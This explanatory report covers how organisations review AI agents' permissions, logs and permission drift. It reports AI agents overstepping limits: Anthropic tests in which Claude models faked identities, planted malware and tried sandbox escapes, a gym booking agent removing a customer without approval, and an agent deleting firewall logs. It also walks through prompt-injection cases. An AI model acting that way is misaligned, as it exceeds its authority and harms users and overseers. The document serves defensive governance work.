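# Reviewing AI agents' permissions over time, and the evidence that explains their actions

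## What an AI agent is permitted to do, and what records it leaves

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools and credentials. Organisations use agents to repair software, sort support tickets and handle purchasing. This work requires access to their systems. An agent that repairs software, for example, has to read and change the code. The organisation running an agent therefore decides which systems it may access and what it may do there. The organisation also has to account for what the agent did when something goes wrong or an auditor asks. Companies have long done the same for employees and ordinary automated programs, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Both tasks are harder with agents, mainly because nobody specifies in advance which steps an agent will take.

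### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a surrounding program called the host. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The host gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names one tool and supplies its inputs. The host executes the call and adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the host stops the loop.

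Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues of a code repository. (A repository is a project's store of files; an issue is a bug report or request filed against the project.) The model calls one tool to list the issues' titles and a second tool to read each issue in turn, then writes the summary. Strangers may have written some of those issues, and their text enters the same stream as the user's instructions, so a sentence planted in an issue can redirect the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to call a tool should count only as a proposal, and that software outside the model should decide whether the call goes ahead.

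Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling tools and describing them to models. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

The service that receives a tool call normally checks a credential before carrying out the call. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can receive authority. A user can delegate some of their own authority to the agent, or the organisation can issue authority to the agent's own identity.

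On the first route, the user logs in and gives the agent an access token, a string of characters that works in place of a password. According to *Managing your personal access tokens*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, a GitHub token carries the access of the person who created it, restricted by any limits, or scopes, that person selected. The agent then acts on that person's behalf and can do whatever they can do within those limits.

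The second route resembles a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. But Surapani and colleagues point out that a conventional service account runs a stable program against a fixed set of resources, whereas an agent chooses among its tools while it runs. Knowing which account made a call therefore explains much less about why the call happened when the caller is an agent.

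Authority can also pass from one agent to another. An orchestrating agent splits a task among sub-agents, which may call tools with a credential that identifies the software they run on but not the user who started the work. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should shrink at each handoff, so that a sub-agent assigned to summarise documents does not inherit the power to edit them. Common credentials make this difficult. A scope such as "email.send" lets its holder send email but does not specify the recipient or the task.

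### What an agent can do and what it may do

A small incident from August 2026 shows the difference between an agent's abilities, access and permissions, which are easily confused. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had reserved classes in an Australian gym's booking system further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), whose cyber security centre advises Australian organisations, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant could not reverse it.

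The model behind the assistant had the *capability* to work out how to change bookings, and it had *technical access* because the booking system accepted the changes. But it lacked *permission*, because neither the gym's rules nor the user had authorised what it did. A permission is an action on a resource that someone with the right to decide has authorised the agent to take.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, make nearly the same distinctions. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that an environment offers an AI system, and "permissions" for the authorisation to use them. Capability, access and permissions can change independently. An organisation that switches to a stronger model, for example, raises the agent's capability without changing its access or permissions.

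Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as the set of operations on resources that it can cause its deployment to perform, whether directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. That set may be larger than the list of permissions on file, for instance where a tool server has kept its own credential.

### Least privilege, and why organisations grant more

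The standard rule for how much to permit is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder that security engineers still cite, includes this principle. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the tutorial expanded a 1974 article in which Saltzer listed five design principles and discussed the security of Multics, an early multi-user computer system.

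Saltzer and Schroeder supported the rule of least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when a question arises about the misuse of a privilege (page reprinted in *Principles*, Levchenko's 2017 slides for a computer security course). The rule was therefore relevant to investigations from the start. In the same paper, they call the entity that receives authorisations a "principal" and define it as the unit of accountability.

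In practice, permissions have been far looser. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows which found that 99.8% had more permissions than their jobs needed. Both findings predate the recent spread of agents, so they are better evidence about the systems that agents are now joining than about agents themselves. The first also comes from a company that sells identity software.

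Administrators have several reasons to grant an agent broad permissions. To grant exactly enough, they have to know beforehand what a job will require, and for a general-purpose assistant that changes with every task. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people quickly notice a mistake that refuses access, while a mistake that allows it may go unnoticed in normal use, so administrators are more likely to hear about permissions that are too narrow.

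*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". The organisation evaluates these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

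Asking the user to approve each step may not solve the problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure does not measure how many of those approvals were mistakes, but users who approve that often may not be weighing each request.

An ordinary program would leave many of its excess permissions unused, but an agent may use them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of the cases where a less privileged one would have worked.

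### An agent that summarises issues

Parkinson and colleagues use a request to summarise a repository's open issues to show how far an agent's permissions can exceed what its task needs. Their agent is a coding assistant that works through GitHub's MCP server, which offers GitHub's functions to agents as tools. The user has given it a "classic" personal access token with the "repo" scope. This token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and covers every repository the user can access. The task needs two read-only tools on one repository.

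In the same paper's worked example, the user has 50 repositories. If a permission is an operation paired with a resource, 40 tools across those repositories make up to 2,000 permissions, of which the task needs two.

Excess permissions are a practical danger. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could read only that public repository would have prevented the attack.

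When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens in October 2022, it acknowledged that classic tokens reach everything their user can access and "are allowed to live forever". A fine-grained token can be limited to reading a single repository, though it always includes read access to every public repository on GitHub. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens but lists some things they cannot yet do. For example, a user who contributes to a public project without being a member still needs a classic token to write there.

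In January 2026, GitHub (2026) added automatic filtering to its MCP server, which now offers an agent only the tools that its token's permissions allow. This helps only to a limited extent because the filter doesn't account for the agent's task, so an agent with a broad token still sees a broad list of tools.

The harder objection to a narrow token is that the next job may need different access. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A user who has to create a new token every time will be tempted to create one with broad access.

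### What a run leaves behind

When the assistant has written its summary, up to three records of the run may exist, in different hands.

The fullest record is the transcript, which the agent's host can keep. It contains the user's request, whatever the model wrote about its reasons, and each tool call and output. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that enterprises could collect prompts, responses and tool calls from GitHub's own Copilot assistants. An administrator has to switch the feature on. Of the three records, only the transcript is likely to contain the model's stated reasoning, but that reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the action.

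The tool provider also keeps its own log. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that when someone uses a token to act, the log entry includes the token's scopes, where these apply, and a hash that identifies the token without revealing it. An investigator can use the hash to find every logged event that involved the same token. For Copilot, GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists further fields that mark the actor as an agent, link the event to a session and name the person who started it. Events from an outside assistant using a user's personal token have no such label. If the user also runs scripts with that token, the hash will not distinguish the agent's actions from the scripts'.

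Reading leaves less of a record than writing. GitHub includes API requests in an enterprise's log stream only after an owner turns that on, and *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) notes that the stream omits requests to public repositories. If the issues belong to a public project, the summarising run may leave almost nothing in the provider's log.

The third record is in the identity system, which handles logins across an organisation. It can show which identity signed in, when, and to what. It may show nothing about this run, because GitHub can check a stored token without a fresh login to that system. If an agent does have its own identity there, the logs still need careful reading. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, files agents' activity under older categories, so some agents appear as service principals, the entries used for applications, and others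 as users. Microsoft states that Entra's audit logs do not distinguish agents from other identities by default. Sign-ins may be in any of four logs, depending on whether the agent used a person's authority or its own, though Microsoft provides a filter that picks out agents.

### Two questions that depend on each other

An organisation that runs this assistant needs to find out whether the permissions it granted the agent are still right for the job, the model now in use and the systems around it. It also needs to find out what evidence shows why the agent did something that matters.

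Permission drift occurs when the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what it should be permitted to do gradually widens. Because of this drift, reviewers need to keep asking the first question, and they need records of use to answer it. Before withdrawing the 16 tools that can write, a reviewer will want to know whether the assistant has ever used them, and on which repositories. A log that leaves out reads could badly mislead that reviewer, since a read permission the agent uses every day would look unused.

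Answering the second question requires knowing what the agent was permitted to do. Suppose text from a private repository turns up in a public one. If the assistant held only a read-only token for a single public repository and could reach no other credential, investigators can rule it out. If it held the classic token, they have to consider it along with everyone else who could have written to the public repository. They then have to establish whether the user asked for the copying, a planted instruction caused it, or the model came to do it some other way. Investigators need to know what the permissions were on the day of the copying, which the current settings may no longer show.

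## How permissions stop fitting an agent's job

Permission drift can happen when an agent collects new permissions, or when its permissions stay the same while its job, tools, model or the agents around it change. The second kind is harder to notice because this month's list of permissions will match last month's. Few people may be comparing the lists anyway. Parkinson and colleagues describe the identities and roles beneath most agents as slow to change, with periodic reviews "if at all".

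### Broad grants at launch

The purchasing agent mentioned earlier comes from a scenario in the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies. The organisation checks the agent's broad access only at launch, and other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments without setting off any alert.

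Security engineers call it a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets a trusted program to act for them. The agent acts under its real identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to discover the attack.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies do not estimate how often anything like it happens, but it shows why an agent can keep inappropriate permissions for so long. The purchasing agent does its job well, and no failure prompts anyone to check its permissions. Meanwhile, the damage it could do grows because more of the organisation depends on it.

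Two figures from the previous section suggest that excess grants are common. The claim that identities use only 1% of their permissions comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. Parkinson and colleagues take it from a March 2023 post by Joy Chik on Microsoft's security blog, and describe it as one vendor's analysis of several clouds. An account may need some of its unused permissions in an emergency, so the share that those identities could safely have lost is probably somewhat below 99%.

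The other figure, that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too many permissions, comes from an academic paper, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. Workflows are scripts that build, test or publish software automatically. Nearly all of those analysed could write to their repository's code, mainly because GitHub gave every workflow write access by default. On GitLab, a competing service, developers had to set up a key before a workflow could write to the code.

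The 99.8% therefore mostly reflects one company's default setting at the time, which very few developers had changed. It also depends on the researchers' view that most workflows only need to read code and write to deployments, so a workflow with a good reason to change code could count as over-privileged. Still, the study is good evidence that people rarely revisit broad permissions that cause them no trouble.

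### A changed job or a departed owner

An agent's job can change in small steps. If a user lets the GitHub assistant described earlier write code to fix a build, the assistant will keep that permission even if the user goes back to asking only for summaries. The extra permission causes no trouble, so nobody has a reason to remove it. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can add up to far more access than an agent should have. They see this risk in their own proposal, under which repeated requests can lead an owner to raise an agent's normal level of access.

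The people who give an agent its tasks can also change. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices to install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting evidence that the employee had no authority to delete. Its file permissions might have been tolerable if the IT group alone could give it instructions.

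The effect of staff changes depends on whose authority the agent uses. If it acts through a user's classic GitHub token, its access grows whenever the user joins another project. If it has its own identity, it can keep running after the person who set it up has left. The remaining staff may not know which permissions it needs for its job and may hesitate to remove any in case something breaks.

The agencies recommend keeping a registry that ties each agent to an approved role, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. This would catch unregistered agents, but it would miss a registered agent whose purpose had lapsed unless the registry also recorded the agent's current owner and job. It is unclear how many such agents exist, and the cloud and workflow figures above cannot be used to estimate the number because they do not cover ownership.

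### Tools that gain functions

Administrators often approve a tool by name, and the tool's developer can later change what it does. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, counted the GitHub assistant's tools in version 1.11.0 of GitHub's MCP server, released on 25 August 2026. If a later version adds a function that the user's token already covers, the assistant could use that function without anyone granting a permission, and the token's settings would look the same.

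Some changes to an agent's tools are even less visible. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that tools can load new software packages while they run, which may expose an agent to unchecked code. It also warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An update that only rewrites a tool's description could therefore change which tool an agent uses.

In another scenario from the guidance, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker then compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions that are out of date, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for each request, and then reach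 neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies advise organisations to approve particular versions of tools and to verify them regularly. This prevents a tool from gaining functions unnoticed, but staff have to spend time checking each update before the agent can use it, including updates that fix security flaws.

### A new model behind the same permissions

When an organisation replaces the model behind an agent, the agent still calls services under the same identity, but the new model may use the same permissions quite differently.

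Anthropic published some evidence about such differences in September 2026, after Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Its researchers simulated the situation with an exercise that asked each model to find a hidden piece of information, but the only solution lay outside the exercise's stated scope. They then counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

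Another simulation used ordinary coding work, including data engineering and machine learning. The models could not complete these tasks without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an environment that is meant to confine them. Anthropic tested the same eight models in both simulations:

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action (security exercise) | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape (coding tasks) |
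|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models did not always behave better. An organisation that moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have got a model that took harmful actions more often in the security exercise but tried to escape less often in the coding tasks. So a model's good behaviour on one kind of work may be weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

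Training can also greatly change a model's behavior. In a third simulation, Anthropic tested whether models would attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the eight models did, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

Anthropic gives reasons for caution about these rates. They are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear authorisation arise in real use. It also warns against ranking the models closely, because the results depend on details of the auditor. In every run of the security exercise with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, so Anthropic is cautious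 about how far the results generalise to the real world.

Given these reservations, the percentages are poor estimates of what an agent would do in a company's purchasing department. They better support the narrower claim that a permission suited to one model may not suit its successor. Organisations may find it hard to detect the difference themselves. Anthropic's own testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

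### Approvals given by habit

Some agents ask a person for approval before they act. This should keep their permissions close to what the person wants, but only if the person considers each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. The article gives no sample size or dates for this figure.

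In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an approval rate of 97%, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from inattention, because most individual commands are routine and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

In a more direct test of attention from the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have taken less care than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that was true throughout each session, so it does not easily explain why they did worse as the prompts accumulated. Anthropic also had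 an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

A careless approval covers only one action, but it contributes to drift when the user gets tired of the prompts and writes a standing rule. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything its user can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

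As users gain experience, they also seem to give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Some of this increase may reflect people changing a default that required approval for every action. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

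Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. This interpretation seems plausible for coding, where a user can often see a mistake and undo it. It is less reassuring for actions that take effect at once, such as a payment. The data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

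Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used the automated check, called auto mode, by default unless the user had chosen another setting. Auto mode sets aside the broadest standing rules while it is on. The rules stay in the settings file, though, and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, when the user could easily have forgotten about them.

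Automated approval can also interpret a person's consent too broadly. In an early test, Anthropic found that its classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that its staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

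### Permissions that combine across agents

A set of agents can be unsafe even if each of their permissions is appropriate. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss two kinds of influence. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access to it. An agent may also write to a file or queue that other agents read, and so cause actions that its own permissions do not allow.

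Parisel proposes a way to calculate this reach. The organisation first arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, their departments at depth 2, and so on. The distance between two different resources is

2^−(2D + 1) × F,

where D is the depth of the lowest part of the tree that contains both, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that reflects how sensitive they are. At the lowest sensitivity, resources in different departments of one division are 1/8 apart. Resources in different teams of one department are 1/32 apart.

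In this model, one agent influences another if it can write to a resource that the other reads and if their permissions span a large enough distance. The reviewer measures this span as the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write to and anything the second can read, and compares it with a threshold the organisation has chosen. Agents that can message each other directly also count as influencing each other. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through intermediaries.

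In a hypothetical case using these definitions, a company runs three agents in one division, assigns the lowest sensitivity to all the resources involved, and sets its threshold at 1/8.

| Agent | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Supplier emails (Purchasing) | Supplier records (Purchasing) |
| Approval | Supplier records (Purchasing); budgets (Finance) | Approvals (Finance) |
| Payment | Approvals (Finance); delivery records (Warehouse) | Payments (Finance) |

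None of these permissions looks wrong. The intake agent cannot approve or pay anything, and the approval agent cannot pay. The payment agent needs to see what the company has approved and whether the goods have arrived.

The intake agent writes supplier records, which the approval agent reads. The approval agent can also read budgets, which are 1/8 away from supplier records, so this connection meets the threshold. The approval agent writes approvals, which the payment agent reads. The payment agent can also read delivery records, which are 1/8 away from approvals, so this connection meets the threshold too. The payment agent reads nothing that the intake agent writes, so the two have no direct connection. The intake agent holds only two permissions itself, but through the approval agent its effective autonomy covers all eight in the table, including the permission to make payments.

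A dishonest supplier could try to exploit this chain by hiding an instruction in an email. The intake agent might copy false bank details into the supplier's record, the approval agent might accept an invoice that matches the record, and the payment agent might pay it. If company policy requires supplier emails and payments to stay separate, Parisel's test would flag the arrangement.

Such a chain can also form gradually. If the company had launched the intake agent a year before the payment agent, the intake agent's permissions would have stayed the same, but its reach would have grown on the day the payment agent began reading approvals. The team responsible for the intake agent might not have heard about the change. Similarly, in the procurement scenario, other agents come to depend on the purchasing agent after its only review.

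The method is deliberately cautious and will probably produce many false alarms. If the company recorded that approvals release payments, the method would flag the approval and payment agents even without the intake agent, though many companies want that arrangement. Parisel acknowledges that a path in the model does not show that data or commands ever travelled along it, and that the model ignores time, the state of a workflow and conditional approvals. A rule that a person must confirm any change of bank details could break the chain above, but the calculation would give the same result. Parisel also leaves the precision of the results to future work. The method requires a new calculation whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, so the company needs an accurate, current list of what every agent can read and write.

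## How a permission review is carried out

In a permission review, the reviewer decides whether to keep, narrow or revoke each permission an agent holds. The procedure comes from reviews of employees' accounts and needs a few additions for agents. The repository assistant described earlier, which summarises issues using its user's classic GitHub token, is a good test case because its permissions are much broader than its job requires.

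### Listing agents, owners and permissions

The reviewer starts by listing the agents that are running and the person responsible for each. Microsoft recommends that every agent have its own identity, a named owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. The repository assistant may well have none of these. It acts through a person's token, so a list of the organisation's accounts would show that person but not the agent. The reviewer would have to ask users which assistants they run, or search their computers for software that holds tokens.

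Without a statement of purpose, which is easy to skip, the reviewer has nothing to compare the permissions with. Suppose the assistant's owner writes that the assistant summarises one repository's open issues every week and repairs the project's build when it breaks, which happens about once a year.

Next, the reviewer lists the agent's effective permissions, including inherited ones. The token's settings show a single scope, "repo", which the reviewer has to expand into the 2,000 or so permissions counted earlier. Some of these may come from teams the user belongs to. The reviewer also lists whatever a tool server's own credential allows.

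The list should cover every system the agent can reach. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Administrators who each review only their own system would probably miss the combined risk.

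### Granted, used and needed permissions

The reviewer then compares the list with the logs. *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends automated scans for permissions an agent has not used. AWS sells the scanning tools it recommends, but it also warns that scans alone produce "findings no one acts on". It wants people to judge whether an unused permission is still needed for upcoming work.

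Scans cannot settle that question because they deal with only two of the three sets of permissions that matter:

- G, the permissions the organisation has granted
- U, the permissions the agent used during the period under review
- N, the permissions the agent needs for its job

Over-privilege consists of the permissions an agent has been granted but doesn't need. A reviewer can find the granted permissions in the agent's settings and, if the logs are complete, work out from them which permissions it has used. Logs don't record which permissions the agent needs, because that depends on what the owner wants it to do and on what may come up later. A scan lists the permissions that were granted but not used, and a hurried reviewer may mistake that list for the over-privilege.

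For the repository assistant, a review covering 90 days might produce the following results. All four rows are in G.

| Permission | Used in 90 days? | Needed? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues in the project's repository | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Change code in the project's repository | No | Yes, about once a year | Revoke, and grant again when the build breaks |
| Read issues in an unrelated private repository | Yes | No | Revoke, and find out why the agent used it |
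| Change code in the other 49 repositories | No | No | Revoke |

A scan would correctly assess the permissions in the first and last rows. It would report the second as excess, although the agent sometimes needs it, and would wrongly pass the third.

The logs may also contain calls that a service refused. A refusal can mean that the agent lacks a permission it needs or that it tried something it should not have, and the reviewer has to read the surrounding steps to tell which. If the logs show that the agent completed an action that is not on the list, either the list is incomplete or a system accepted an action that nobody had authorised.

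### Permissions needed once a year

If the build breaks at random times, on average once a year, the number of breakages in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of none in *t* days is

e^(−t/365).

For 90 days this is e^(−0.247), or about 78%. So a reviewer who looks at the last 90 days of logs will usually see no use of a permission that the agent really does need. A longer period helps slowly:

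| Period of logs | Chance that the permission looks unused |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 78% |
| 180 days | 61% |
| 1 year | 37% |
| 3 years | 5% |

When an agent needs a permission at a fixed time each year, such as to close the accounts every December, a full year of logs will always include its use, but a random 90-day period will miss it about 75% of the time.

The 90-day period is realistic. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is an "inactive user account"* (2022) defines an account as inactive under the payment card industry's rules once nobody has used it for more than 90 days. But that definition applies to whole accounts, so an agent that works every week would never meet it, no matter how many of its individual permissions went unused.

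The share of apparently unused permissions that an agent needs can be far below 78%. Suppose an agent holds 200 permissions it will never need or use and 10 that it needs once a year. A 90-day scan would flag about 208 permissions as unused, but the agent would need only about 8 of them, or 4%. Removing a flagged permission would usually be right, so the reviewer should focus on finding the few exceptions.

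For those exceptions, the decision depends mainly on how much harm a refusal would do. If the assistant cannot repair the build until its owner restores write access, the team may lose an hour. That delay seems worth accepting to remove a permission that would otherwise sit unused for most of the year, available to anyone who hijacks the agent. An agent that isolates a hacked server at night is a harder case, since an hour's delay could do serious damage. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency, makes an exception of this kind for "accounts of last resort", which stay available and have no automatic removal date.

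### Permissions used without need

The opposite error is harder to find. In the third row of the first table, the assistant read issues in an unrelated private repository, perhaps because a search returned a similar bug there. The log now records that the permission was used, so a scan will leave it in place. If the agent does this every few weeks, every review based on usage will keep the permission.

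This is probably more common with agents than with ordinary programs, which use only the permissions that a programmer's code calls for. In the test of tool choice mentioned earlier, about half the agents often picked a more privileged tool than they needed. Usage data from such an agent would make some of its unnecessary permissions look necessary.

To catch this error, the reviewer can compare some of the agent's actions with the tasks it was working on, or repeat a few typical tasks in a test environment without the permission. If the assistant still writes adequate summaries, it did not need the other repository for those tasks. The test is weaker evidence about unusual tasks, which may be the reason someone granted the permission.

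### Revoking permissions and checking the result

Once the owner agrees, the user can create a fine-grained token that only allows reading issues in the project's repository, and give it to the assistant. They can then delete the classic token, but should first check what else uses it, since any scripts that share it will stop working.

An agent can keep its access after a permission is revoked. Its computer may hold a second credential, or it may get the same permission through another team. A service may also keep relying on an earlier authorisation decision, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's customer support scenario. NIST distinguishes systems that withdraw privileges immediately from those where users have to restart their sessions before a change takes effect. In the second kind, an agent that keeps a session open for a long time also keeps the revoked privileges for that time.

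The reviewer should therefore test the result. They can use the assistant's own setup to try to read an issue in another private repository and to create a file in a disposable branch of the project's repository. Both attempts should fail, and the weekly summary should still work. Microsoft also recommends practising the more drastic steps in advance, including disabling an agent's identity and replacing its credentials, with a shutdown mechanism that "actually invalidates credentials and tokens".

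The last step is to record what the reviewer decided and why. AWS asks for findings with timestamps, the corrective action and a sign-off for each review. It would also help to record the model version, the period of logs examined and the reason for keeping any permission that looked unused. Otherwise the next reviewer will have to ask the same questions about that permission, or may assume that somebody had a good reason to keep it. Dated records also preserve the permission history that investigators need.

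### When to review

Many organisations review access on fixed dates. If inappropriate permissions arise at random times and each review catches all of them, they last on average for half the time between reviews. With a six-month cycle, the average is three months and the longest possible is six.

Real reviews miss things. If each review has an independent probability *p* of catching an inappropriate permission, and the interval is *T*, the permission lasts on average

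T/2 + T(1 − p)/p.

The first term is the wait for the next review, and the second is the extra time added by reviews that miss the problem. If reviews happen every six months and catch half of inappropriate permissions, an inappropriate permission stays in place for nine months on average. Reviewing every three months would cut that to four and a half months, while keeping the six-month cycle but catching 90% would cut it to about three months and three weeks. So an organisation with careless reviews may gain more from improving them than from holding them more often, especially if more frequent reviews make reviewers more careless.

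The formula probably underestimates how often misses are repeated, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague approved a permission last time may be more inclined to approve it again.

Reviews triggered by events can avoid much of the delay, because many causes of drift have a known date. The organisation can require a review before a change of model, a new tool, a new kind of task or a transfer to another owner takes effect. Microsoft recommends mandatory re-approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially. An incident should also trigger a review, though it may be sensible to restrict the agent first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

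The difficulty is making sure someone notices the event. AWS recommends immediate alerts when anyone modifies an agent's permissions. These would detect an unauthorised grant within minutes, but not a new model, a departed owner or a changed job, since none of these alters the permissions. Notice of these changes has to come from elsewhere, such as the process for releasing new models or the personnel department's list of leavers.

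Calendar reviews are still useful because they catch drift that no event marks, such as when a user gradually stops asking the assistant to fix builds and it no longer needs write access. They also catch events that went unreported. AWS advises setting the review interval by risk, so an agent with write access to production data is reviewed more often than one that only looks up information. It considers it a mistake to review every agent on the same schedule, or to review only once a year or after incidents.

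### Review intervals in security standards

Two widely used security standards leave much of the timing to the organisation, particularly for accounts that no person uses directly.

NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, sets no interval for permission reviews. One control requires organisations to review accounts at a frequency they define, and its examples of account types include service accounts. Another requires them to review the privileges of whichever roles or classes of users they select, "to validate the need for such privileges", and to remove or reassign privileges where necessary. An organisation could review its agents monthly or every three years and still follow this text. NIST's most recent update, in August 2025, changed neither control.

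NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI, with separate guidance for single agents and for systems of several agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.) As of 20 October 2026, NIST still listed both as proposed use cases and had released only one draft outline, for predictive AI.

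PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which covers organisations that handle card data, requires a review of all user accounts and their privileges at least once every six months. For application and system accounts, the organisation sets the frequency through its own documented risk analysis. In both cases, the organisation must correct inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Both rules became mandatory after 31 March 2025. Version 4.0.1, which contains both rules, was still current when the Council invited comments on it between June and July in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

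Agents fit awkwardly into this division. An agent with its own identity most naturally counts as an application account, so the six-month maximum would not apply to it. An agent that uses a person's token falls under that person's account, which somebody must review every six months. But the reviewer will probably ask whether the access suits the person's job. A senior engineer may have good reasons to write to 50 repositories, and a reviewer could correctly approve this without considering whether the engineer's agent should have the same access.

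### Reviewers who approve without looking

A manager who receives a list of 2,000 permissions with a button to approve them all may press it without checking the list. The record would look much like that of a careful review in which nothing needed changing.

In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, described earlier, testers caught fewer of the planted dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. The result may not apply to access reviewers, who set time aside to look for problems, whereas the testers were approving single commands while trying to finish a coding task. But access reviewers also have some disadvantages, since entries on a permissions list are more abstract than a command about to run, and the reviewer may never have seen the agent at work.

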